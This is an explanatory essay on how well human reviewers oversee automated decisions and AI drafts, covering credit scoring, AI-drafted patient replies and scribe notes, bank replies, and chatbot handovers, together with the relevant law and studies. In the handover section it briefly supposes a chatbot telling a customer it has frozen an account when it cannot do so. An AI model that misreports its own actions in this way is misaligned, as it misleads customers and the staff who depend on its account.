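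Our applicant would probably spot the outdated credit figure with any of these explanations. She would be more likely to miss the significance of the takeover, particularly if the letter set out the rule and she saw that the bank had applied it correctly. A letter that listed all her data and showed how much each factor counted might help with both, but none of the four groups saw that combination. Even in the best group, about half the participants accepted the refusal that ignored a relevant factor. The reviewing officer therefore has to look for such errors himself instead of waiting for applicants to point them out.

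### What shapes a reviewer's real influence

Züger and colleagues, most of them at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, studied how much influence staff have in German consumer lending. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, 10 of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and representatives of SCHUFA and the financial regulator.

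HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes a process in which software combines the bank's own data with an outside credit score and shows a traffic light. Green means that front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means that they should refuse it. Yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the recommendation. When the data are clear, front-desk staff have no authority to decide, except in rare cases.

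The employee who meets the applicant therefore often has the least power to change the result. If our applicant's 390 produced a red light, the adviser might hear about the takeover and still have to refuse her. With a yellow light, an analyst could approve the loan, but only if someone had passed that information on. On this account, yellow cases get meaningful human involvement and many red ones at the same bank probably don't.

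Some staff do work around the system's light. One adviser recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave that went ahead because a colleague agreed to process it manually. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the system recorded him as having no income. Staff discretion can also hurt applicants. One interviewee described a credit department that turned down a sound business customer because the department had once had a default in the same sector.

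The researchers identify seven influences on the staff themselves:

- personal contact with the applicant, for front-desk staff;
- freedom to decide, for risk analysts;
- understanding of the scoring system;
- incentives, such as whether a bonus depends on accurate forecasts or on the amount lent;
- the bank's error culture, including whether staff fear punishment for a wrong decision;
- experience, which speeds up decisions but can turn into bias;
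- how staff see their own profession and the value of their judgment.

The systems followed fixed rules that management had approved, and none used machine learning. Yet some employees who worked with them every day called them AI, and some experts greatly overestimated what the systems could do. An officer who believes a system has learned subtle patterns from millions of loans may hesitate to question a red light that comes from a single rule about income.

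The study is based on what experts said about their work. The researchers didn't observe decisions or measure how much each influence mattered. The study covers only Germany, and banks with machine-learning models may work differently. It is better evidence of what can weaken a review than of how often that happens.

Together with the legal rules, it gives a fairly practical picture of what a reviewing employee needs. The AI Act's separate requirement for competence and authority supports this picture.

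| The applicant's claim | What the officer has to understand | What he has to be free to do |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation she can follow | Which of her data the system used, where they came from, and what would have changed the result | Get missing details from the agency or vendor |
| A chance to give her view | Which relevant facts the system lacks or misreads | Talk to her, ask for documents and take the time to read them |
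| A review of the decision | What the score estimates, where the cut-off is, and what the law allows him to consider | Correct the data, recalculate the score, and reach a different result without being penalised for it |

Not every applicant has all three claims. An American lender may owe an applicant only the first, the reasons for its decision, and the officer who drafts them still has to know what lowered the score. A bank can leave the officer free to decide and still require him to record a reason and have a colleague check a sample of his decisions, as long as it examines the cases where he confirmed the system's recommendation as well as those where he overrode it. If only overrides need a written reason and a manager's signature, confirming is always easier.

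### A reviewer who agrees 99% of the time

An acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a loan officer reviews recommendations carefully. If he confirms 990 of 1,000 recommended refusals, he may be rubber-stamping them, or he may have reversed the ten that were wrong.

Call a refusal mistaken if an officer who knew all the relevant facts would have reversed it. With *e*, *c* and *f* as before (the error rate, the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs wrongly changed),

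share of refusals reversed = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The bank knows only the left side, which is 1%. Very different values on the right can produce it, as three invented officers show:

| | Careful officer | Officer who reverses at random | Deferential officer with a poor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistaken refusals | 12 | 12 | 100 |
| Mistaken refusals he reverses | 9 | 0 | 10 |
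| Correct refusals he reverses | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Agreement with the model | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Mistaken refusals that remain | 3 | 12 | 90 |

The deferential officer never reverses a correct refusal, so his overrides would look excellent if the bank examined nothing else. But he leaves 90 people with a mistaken refusal. A minimum override rate wouldn't fix this, because the officer who reverses refusals at random could meet any target.

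The finding in the SCHUFA judgment that low scores almost always led to refusal is a kind of agreement rate, meaning how often lenders' decisions match the score. A high rate is reasonable evidence that the score has great influence, and it supports the Court's conclusion that the agency should have to explain the score. It is much weaker evidence about how carefully loan officers review applications, because a careful officer and a careless one would both refuse most people with a very high risk of default.

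A bank could test how much its loan officers rely on a model's recommendation by changing the recommendation while keeping the application the same. It would give its officers a set of old applications, showing each one with the recommendation "refuse" to half the officers and "approve" to the other half. Some difference between the two groups' decisions would be reasonable, because a good model's recommendation is evidence. But if almost all the officers agreed with whichever recommendation they saw, they would be adding very little judgment of their own.

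The bank could tell the three officers above apart even faster by giving them files with known mistakes. Given 50 mistaken refusals, the careful officer would reverse about 38, the deferential one about five, and the one who reverses at random probably none or one. The bank would also need a second officer to review a random sample of real refusals without seeing the model's recommendation, because test files can't show how many mistakes the model makes in ordinary work.

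Ordinary records can also help show whether officers really review refusals. The most useful files are those of applicants who contest a refusal and send new evidence, such as a card statement showing that they use 40% of their limit, not 60%. If an officer still confirms 99% of those refusals, the model's general accuracy does little to justify that rate, because the model never had the new evidence.

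## Approving messages and notes that an AI has drafted

In one form of human in the loop, a language model drafts text, a person checks it, and it goes out under that person's name. A doctor who approves an AI-drafted letter vouches for every sentence in it, rather than agreeing with one recommendation as a loan officer does when confirming a refusal. Two common uses in clinics are replies to patients' messages and notes of visits. More than 100 health systems already use AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

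### How errors get into a reply and a note

A patient portal is a secure website or app that patients can use to write to their clinic. When a message arrives, the software passes it to a language model, often with parts of the patient's record, and a draft reply appears in the doctor's inbox. The doctor can send the draft, edit it or write a new reply.

Suppose a patient writes that her left calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight on Sunday, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen. The AI drafts a friendly reply recommending rest, a cold pack and ibuprofen with food. That would be reasonable advice for a strained muscle, but a swollen calf after a flight can mean a blood clot, which a doctor should rule out the same day. The patient also has kidney disease, which makes ibuprofen risky, and the model may have missed this if it didn't receive her full record.

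An AI scribe, also called an ambient scribe, transcribes a consultation and summarises the transcript as a note, which the doctor edits and signs. It can transcribe a word wrongly or leave something out of the summary. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* warns that scribes may struggle with strong accents and fast speech, and may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. Some scribes also write referral letters and assign clinical codes from the same conversation, so one mistake can end up in several documents.

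| Error | In a reply | In a visit note | Where the reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Mentions a blood test the patient never had | Describes a chest examination the doctor didn't do | Test results, or her memory of the visit |
| Omission | Doesn't ask whether the patient is short of breath | Leaves out that he stopped taking his tablets | The patient's own message, or the recording |
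| Wrong urgency | Recommends rest for a possible clot | Turns "come back tomorrow if it's no better" into "follow up as needed" | The patient's own message, or the recording |
| Wrong patient context | Recommends ibuprofen despite kidney disease | Lists his brother's angina as his own | Medical history |

A reviewer can't assume that an AI draft addresses the right person. Parents often send messages from a teenager's account, so a reply about contraception could reach a parent instead of the teenager. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* describes a simulation by Tse and colleagues in which GPT-4 identified the real writer in 76% of messages that someone else had sent for a teenager. It disclosed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases.

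### Why prose is harder to check than a score

A risk score is a single number, while a visit note may contain 40 separate statements. If each statement has a probability *e* of being wrong, the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, and the errors occur independently, then the share of notes that still contain an error after review is

1 − (1 − *e* × (1 − *c*))ⁿ

where *n* is the number of statements. With an invented error rate of 1% and 40 statements, a third of the notes contain at least one error before review. A doctor who catches 80% of the errors would still sign one faulty note in 13. Many of those errors would be trivial, but she can't know which ones matter until she has found them.

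Omissions are harder to find than false statements because nothing on the screen marks the missing sentence. The reviewer has to work out what a good reply would contain, which is much of the work of writing one. To check a visit note, she has to remember what the patient said, and a doctor who signs 20 notes at the end of the day will have forgotten some of it.

When a tired colleague writes a muddled sentence, a reader slows down and may ask what he meant. A language model can write a wrong sentence as smoothly as a right one, so a doctor reviewing its draft gets no such warning and may skim both.

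### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

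On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics reports that only five noticed the child's emergency. Omissions alone don't explain these results, since the misspelled drug name was on the screen.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital therefore can't treat an edit as proof that someone read the draft critically. A doctor may shorten the greeting and add the patient's name without thinking about the diagnosis.

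Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Errors are probably rarer in a real inbox than four in 18.

The study was small, and each kind of error appeared only once. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk, or more careful because they knew researchers would read their replies. All of them worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis if they had written the replies themselves. Some probably would have, but the misspelling and perhaps the vaccination advice came from the drafts.

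### Draft replies to cancer patients

*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compared replies that doctors wrote themselves with AI drafts that they edited. Six radiation oncologists at a Boston hospital each handled 26 invented messages from cancer patients. They first wrote their own replies and later edited drafts from GPT-4 until they considered them fit to send.

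The oncologists rated the unedited drafts as posing a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one. Most of these drafts misjudged the urgency of the problem or failed to convey it. A model can do well on medical exam questions and still have this weakness, because those questions don't usually require it to notice a problem mentioned casually in a message about something else.

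The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies also stayed close to the drafts in content. The drafts gave more education and self-care advice than the oncologists' own replies, but were less likely to tell patients to come in or to describe what the doctor would do next. Chen and colleagues suspect that the oncologists adopted GPT-4's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own.

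Editing drafts also raised the oncologists' agreement with each other on clinical content from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Two people who edit the same text will produce similar replies even if neither has thought much about the patient, so this consistency is less reassuring than it would normally be. If the draft doesn't tell the patient to come in, both replies may leave that out.

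A more favourable reading is that a 34-word reply may be short because the doctor is busy, and a patient might benefit from a clear plan for what to do if her symptoms get worse. The messages were invented, so the study can't show which replies would have led to better care. GPT-4 is far behind the models available now, which probably misjudge urgency less often. That would reduce the harm from following a draft too closely, but it wouldn't make a doctor any more likely to notice a bad draft.

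### Time saved and time spent

A careful check can use up the time that an AI draft saves. A doctor who types 40 words a minute writes a 34-word reply in 51 seconds. Reading a 169-word draft takes her 42 seconds at 240 words a minute. The draft saves her nine seconds if she changes nothing and looks nothing up, and opening the medication list would take longer than that.

The measured time savings are also small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians in an NYU study replied about 20 seconds faster when they used a draft, but that reviewing and editing might offset the gain.

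Staff also spend time on drafts they don't use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used only 19.4% of the drafts, although better instructions to the model raised the share from 12% to 20% during the study. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply.

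If a doctor receives 50 drafts and uses ten, saving 20 seconds on each, she saves 200 seconds in total. But if she glances at each of the other 40 for five seconds, she loses the same 200 seconds.

Other live trials have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies, most of them simulations. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden. They may be right, since editing can be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. But people also skim when they're tired, so a hospital shouldn't take staff satisfaction as evidence of careful review.

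Newer models haven't removed the problem. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports on a study that Dartmouth researchers presented in July 2026. They used 146,000 messages between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors to test drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models. The drafts often contained errors and unnecessary details, and editing them could take longer than writing a reply from scratch. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* explains that the researchers measured how closely each draft matched what a doctor would write. A draft that was better than the doctor's reply would also seem to need editing, so the study may overstate how much editing the drafts need.

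The drafts in the Dartmouth study also often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that AI replies in primary care could be respectful and describe common next steps, but were limited in gathering information and responding to emotion. Missing questions are particularly difficult for a reviewer to catch, because a doctor who is given a finished answer is likely to improve it rather than ask the patient for more information. For example, the right response to "my calf is sore" may be "is it swollen, and are you short of breath?"

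The low rate of use in New York is partly reassuring. Biro and colleagues asked their physicians to review every draft, but doctors in a real clinic can discard drafts that look poor, so the ones they keep are probably better than average. The danger is in messages that only look routine, because a bland draft seems good enough for them.

### What NHS England and California ask of the reviewer

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the person who uses an AI scribe responsible and accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record. That person must check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct any errors before the notes enter the record. If the scribe has translated the conversation, someone who understands the other language may need to check the translation.

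NHS England's guidance for organisations says staff should approve any output before anyone acts on it. It lists overreliance and automation bias among the risks, and tells organisations to train staff and audit clinical notes. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (April 2026) reported that NHS England was again urging organisations to train staff and adopt policies for safe use.

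These are sensible duties, but whether the doctor can fulfil them depends partly on what her employer does with the time a scribe frees up. If the clinic fills that time with more appointments, she has less of it to check notes. City Health Care Partnership, which NHS England gives as an example, uses the time it gains for staff training. A clinic could similarly set aside some of the time for reviewing notes.

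NHS England also allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it destroys the best evidence of an omission. If the scribe left out that a patient had stopped taking his tablets, and the doctor had forgotten it too, nobody can find the mistake later by reading the note. A clinic could keep a small random sample of recordings for a few weeks and have a second clinician compare them with the notes. It would have to tell patients, because NHS England's suggested wording promises them that the recording will be deleted after the check.

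Since 1 January 2025, California's *AB 3030* (California Legislature, 2024) has required clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to include a disclaimer and instructions for contacting a person. A message is exempt from both requirements if a licensed or certified health professional has "read and reviewed" it. The Medical Board of California (2024) says it can act against physicians who break the rule.

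One argument for the exemption is that a doctor who reads, corrects and sends a message has made it her own, much as she would with a letter a secretary drafted. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have a professional read each message instead of sending it automatically.

The exemption applies no matter how well the reviewer checks the draft. Licensed physicians reviewed all the drafts in the planted-error study, so the exemption would presumably have covered the faulty replies they sent. If 50 of 1,000 drafts were faulty and reviewers caught a third of those, about 33 faulty messages would reach patients without a disclaimer. Carolyn Metnick, a health lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, advises clinics not to let review become a rubber stamp, and mentions concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

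A disclaimer wouldn't tell the woman with the swollen calf that she might have a clot, but the contact instructions could help her reach someone who would. Unlike California, NHS England considers it good practice to say that an AI scribe helped write a letter, even after a professional has reviewed it.

California's exemption relies on a professional's review both to hold someone responsible for a message and to show that the message is right. Review is a good basis for responsibility but much weaker evidence of correctness. California could keep the exemption and require clinics to test their reviewers by planting errors in drafts.

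### Draft replies in banks

Bank staff who approve AI-drafted replies face the same kinds of error. Suppose a customer who owes €150,000 on her mortgage asks what it would cost to repay it early. The draft correctly gives the fee as 1%, or €1,500, but leaves out that her fixed-rate period ends in three weeks, after which she could repay without a fee. An employee who checks only whether the draft is true will approve it. To catch the omission, he has to open her contract and consider what she would want to know.

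Urgency matters in banks too. If a customer asks how to read her statement because she doesn't recognise a payment, a reply that only explains the columns could leave a thief with access to her account for another day.

In *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the city's banks, says that banks in the early stage of using generative AI with customers should keep a human in the loop to ensure that the output is accurate and not misleading. The bank's board and senior management remain accountable. The HKMA's definition of hallucination includes output that is incomplete or irrelevant to the context as well as false output, so the mortgage reply would count.

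The HKMA did not define when the early stage ends. According to the HKMA's chief executive, quoted in CNA's *HSBC to open Hong Kong AI Institute following Singapore launch*, about 80% of Hong Kong's banks were already adopting AI by November 2026. A system's age is weak evidence that it is ready to write to customers unsupervised, even if a bank could reasonably argue that its three-year-old system is past the early stage. A measured error rate on the bank's own messages would be a better test.

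On 15 October 2026 the HKMA issued guidance setting out nine principles for responsible AI. The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking* reports that they call for human oversight throughout an AI system's life and replace the High-Level Principles from 2019. The 2024 circular's call for a human in the loop appears to remain in place, because that circular extended a separate set of consumer protection principles, also from 2019.

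In the HKMA's latest trials, wealth-management chatbots scored above 99 out of 100 for accuracy and relevance. If that meant one wrong reply in 100, review would be hard to justify on error counts alone. An employee who caught a third of the errors, as the physicians did, would remove about one error per 300 replies, so he would add more errors than he removed if he spoiled more than about one correct reply in 300. A bank might do better to have him closely review replies about fees, fraud and hardship, where errors are the most expensive, and only sample the rest.

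Some banks also use AI to draft internal documents. Standard Chartered has tested a tool that analyses suspicious transactions and helps staff write reports on them, with people doing the final review, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】渣打歡迎「ART」框架的推出，建構安全高效的金融生態圈* (2026). A reviewer who sees only the finished report can check the payments it describes but can't tell whether the tool missed a more important one.

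Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority argues in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* that people should check AI processes at many points, not only at the end. For a suspicious-transaction report, an investigator could review the account and approve the list of payments before the AI writes about them. That takes longer than approving the finished text, but it gives the investigator a chance to notice a missing payment while still looking at the account.

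## Handing a chatbot conversation to a person

Customers read a chatbot's reply before any staff see it, whereas a doctor who edits an AI draft sees it before the patient does. Staff become involved only after a handover, when the chatbot transfers the conversation to a member of staff. The customer can ask for a handover, or the software can start one when it detects a trigger, such as a mention of fraud or chest pain. This is a weak form of human on the loop, because staff may see only the conversations that reach them and may never find out about a wrong answer that a customer believed.

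### The four steps of a handover

A handover starts when someone or something recognises that the chatbot shouldn't deal with the problem alone. The software then has to transfer the conversation to a person, under rules set by the bank or clinic, and pass on what the customer wrote and what the chatbot said and did. The employee who takes over needs the authority to put things right.

A handover needs all four steps to work, so it can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the handover works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Raising recognition alone to 99% increases that to only 72%.

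Suppose a customer writes to her bank's chatbot on a Friday evening. She says that €1,400 has left her account, that she didn't send it, and that her rent is due on Monday. The bank should stop further payments at once and put her in touch with someone who handles fraud.

A patient with depression uses a clinic's booking chatbot to cancel an appointment. He adds that he won't need any more because he has been thinking about hurting himself. The chatbot should immediately tell him how to reach a crisis line or emergency services, and alert a clinician on duty.

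| Step | How it can fail the bank customer | How it can fail the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | The chatbot explains how to read a statement | It cancels the appointment and ignores the rest of the message |
| Deciding to hand over | It offers help pages first, because the bank wants few conversations to reach staff | It gives a crisis number and closes the chat without alerting anyone |
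| Passing on the context | The employee sees only "payment query" and asks her to start again | The summary reads "patient unhappy with appointments" |
| Authority to put things right | Only the fraud team can freeze the account, and it is away until Monday | A receptionist takes over and can't arrange an urgent assessment |

A button for reaching a person helps the bank customer, who knows that something is wrong. It would not help a patient who asks for more painkillers for his back and mentions in passing that he has gone numb between the legs. The numbness can be a sign of nerve compression that needs emergency treatment, but he may not know that. The clinic needs a chatbot that automatically hands the conversation to a person when a patient mentions symptoms like this.

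Like any system that looks for something rare, an automatic trigger can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a clinic's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a week, and in 20 of them the patient is at risk of self-harm. A trigger that catches 90% of these and wrongly goes off in 1% of the others gives staff 18 real alerts and about 100 false ones. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes nearly 20 hours a week, and the trigger still misses two patients at risk. If the clinic plans staff time for only the 18 real alerts, some of those patients will have to wait while staff review false ones.

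### What the employee needs to know about the chatbot

An employee who takes over a conversation from a chatbot has to know what it has already told the customer. If the chatbot wrongly told her that a refund would arrive within 48 hours, she may be counting on that money to pay her rent. The employee should explicitly correct the mistake, because a customer who hears two different answers can't tell which one to follow.

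The employee also has to know what the chatbot can do. A language model can write "I have frozen your account" even if it has no connection to the system that freezes accounts. The transcript is therefore good evidence of what the customer believes, but the employee needs to check the account itself to see what has happened to her money. The employee also needs to find out whether the chatbot verified the customer's identity before discussing the account.

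Some software makes the handoff easier. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes a Salesforce product in which the employee opens the same console the AI used, and a Genesys product that can pass on the full history. But an employee who reads 240 words a minute needs five minutes for a 1,200-word transcript, and a distressed customer may not wait that long. An AI summary is faster to read but can leave out an important sentence. A bank could show the employee the customer's latest messages in full, beside a list of the chatbot's promises and the actions the bank's systems recorded.

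If the chatbot has given a wrong answer, it may have given the same answer to other people. The employee needs a way to report the error to someone who can correct the chatbot or stop it from answering questions on that topic. Someone should then look for the other people who were given the wrong answer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian case shows what can happen when staff recognise a chatbot's mistake but don't correct it. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the week and was refused.

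Moffatt had also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking and heard that the fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply for that fare later. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon but didn't refund the difference. The second employee had the context and recognised the problem, but either lacked the authority to pay or chose not to.

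In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over information its chatbot gave a customer. That finding requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

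The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Other courts could decide a similar case differently, because the tribunal is a small-claims body and Air Canada weakened its defence by failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. But the same reasoning could apply to a bank whose chatbot promises a refund, so an employee who takes over the conversation can't safely dismiss the promise as the software's mistake and has to find out whether the customer has acted on it.

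### Complaints about American bank chatbots

In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reviewed the market for chatbots and complaints about them. By then, the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and about 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* describes "doom loops", in which customers keep getting the same unhelpful answers and can't reach a person. One customer with a payment due that day expected a late fee because the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles. Another chat repeatedly told a customer to log in when they were trying to contest a debt with a company where they had no account.

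An agent on a bank's chat service told a third customer that the bank would open a dispute and give a provisional credit within 48 hours. Nothing happened, and a second agent confirmed that the first had never opened the dispute. The second agent made the same promise but couldn't give a case number. After another 48 hours, the customer was talking to a third agent. The complaint doesn't make clear whether these agents were people or software, but reaching a person would have helped only if that person could open the dispute.

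Complaints can't show how often chatbots fail, because satisfied customers rarely write to a regulator. Many chatbots at that time followed fixed rules and recognised a dispute only if the customer used particular words. Current language models should be much better at understanding what a customer means. That improves the first step of a handover, which is recognising the dispute, but it doesn't give the employee who takes over any more authority.

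The report was research, so it never created legal duties. It isn't among the 67 guidance documents listed for withdrawal in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). But that notice announced that the bureau was cutting its enforcement back to what the law requires, and the CFPB (2025) later reported that it had closed many investigations. In September 2026, the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) said that the bureau's future had rarely been more uncertain. The consumer laws discussed in the report still apply to chatbots, and states can enforce some of them, but the CFPB is probably less likely to act against an American bank with a poor chatbot than it was in 2023.

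### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it no longer needed 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. The bank expected 2,000 fewer calls a week. According to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025), calls increased instead, and managers had to arrange overtime.

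The bank reversed the decision in August. It said in a statement that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). It let the affected staff keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave voluntarily. Information Age reported that the Finance Sector Union called the reversal a major win after weeks of pressure.

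The rise in calls shows the danger of cutting the staff who receive handovers before measuring how many there will be. It doesn't show that the bot gave bad answers, because calls can rise for many reasons.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company and bank, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. By May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting people for a new customer service pilot.

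Many headlines called this a retreat. Siemiatkowski denied it a week later in the interview *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025), saying that Klarna was giving the AI more work and hiring people for the harder conversations, which it had previously outsourced. In November 2025, Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). Both accounts are consistent with the chatbot handling simple cases well while Klarna kept too few good people for difficult ones.

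Klarna told Kantrowitz that its chatbot resolved chats in an average of two minutes, against 11 for human agents, with equal customer satisfaction and 25% fewer repeat inquiries than before. These are the company's own figures, and they don't compare the chatbot and staff on the same questions. If the chatbot keeps the simple questions and staff get the rest, staff will take longer and may please fewer customers, even if they handle every kind of question better than the chatbot does. Repeat inquiries could have fallen because the chatbot solved more problems or because more customers gave up.

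Evidence from 2026 is mostly about staffing. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* cites a CNBC report that around half of the companies that replaced employees with AI had gone through a costly reversal. That figure covers many kinds of work and doesn't show what happened to customers. New York City's consumer agency, proposing new rules in October, relied on older figures from the research firm Gartner. According to Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* (2026), those figures show that chatbots resolved 58% of returns or cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. The missing €1,400 is much more like a billing dispute. None of these figures shows how many people asked for an employee, how long they waited, or whether the employee solved the problem.

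### What customers gain from automation

Chatbots benefit customers by answering immediately and at any hour. A person who wants to know whether a payment has arrived gains nothing from waiting for an employee. Klarna's assistant works in more than 35 languages, according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*. Most call centres could not offer that many at midnight. The CFPB cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per interaction. A bank could, but does not have to, spend that money on better staff for difficult conversations.

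A chatbot should be judged against the service customers would otherwise get, which is often a long queue or a closed office. On a Friday evening, a chatbot that can freeze an account helps the customer more than a fraud specialist who starts work on Monday. A bank could let its chatbot take protective steps that staff can easily reverse, such as a temporary freeze, and leave refund decisions to a person. A freeze can still do harm, for example by stopping a rent payment, so someone has to follow it up promptly.

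### The right to reach a person

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) gives consumers a right to deal with a person when they buy financial services at a distance, for example online. It has applied through national laws since 19 June 2026. Under Article 16d (Council of the European Union, 2023), a consumer using a company's online tools can request and obtain human intervention before signing a contract. The person must use the same language as the company's required pre-contract information. According to the directive's introduction, this help should be free and available during the company's business hours.

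After the contract is concluded, the right applies only "in justified cases". The introduction gives examples, including renewals and major difficulties for the consumer. A suspected theft just before the rent is due sounds like a major difficulty, but a bank could argue that a disputed payment falls outside Article 16d because the article is about explaining contracts.

The directive's rules on explanations also don't apply when a more specific EU law on a financial service has its own. The directive lists the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance distribution as examples. It therefore covers products that those laws don't, and a mortgage applicant can't rely on it to reach a person instead of a chatbot.

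California and New York City have taken an approach that isn't limited to finance. California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and New York City proposed its rules on 20 October.

| | EU directive | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 19 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Businesses covered | Sellers of financial services at a distance | Companies with annual revenue above $500 million | Businesses that use automated customer service for city consumers |
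| Access to a person | On request, with no time limit stated | Within 15 minutes, or a call-back time within one business day | One button, command or menu choice, or instructions for getting help if nobody is free |
| Main gap | Limited after the contract, and other EU laws take priority | Hospitals are exempt, and a reasonable effort is enough | May not cover national banks |

Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that New York City's proposed rules would not apply to national banks. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* (2026) treats the rules' application to banks, including state-chartered ones, as an open question.

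Businesses have some reasonable objections. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a fixed time limit would push agents to end calls quickly to reach the next person in the queue. Steven Fulop, who heads a New York business group, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem.

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, questioned whether staff under the New York City proposal would solve customers' problems if they had to follow a script or lacked authority. This is a strong objection to all three sets of rules, since a bank could connect every customer within a minute to someone who can only read out the refund policy. New York City's proposal comes closest to addressing it, because it would also make it a deceptive practice to advertise customer service and then repeatedly give irrelevant or wrong answers.

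### Crisis referral

Some American states have separate rules for chatbots that people confide in. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers software that simulates a continuing human relationship. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and must refer them to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars companion chatbots from operating without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include crisis referrals.

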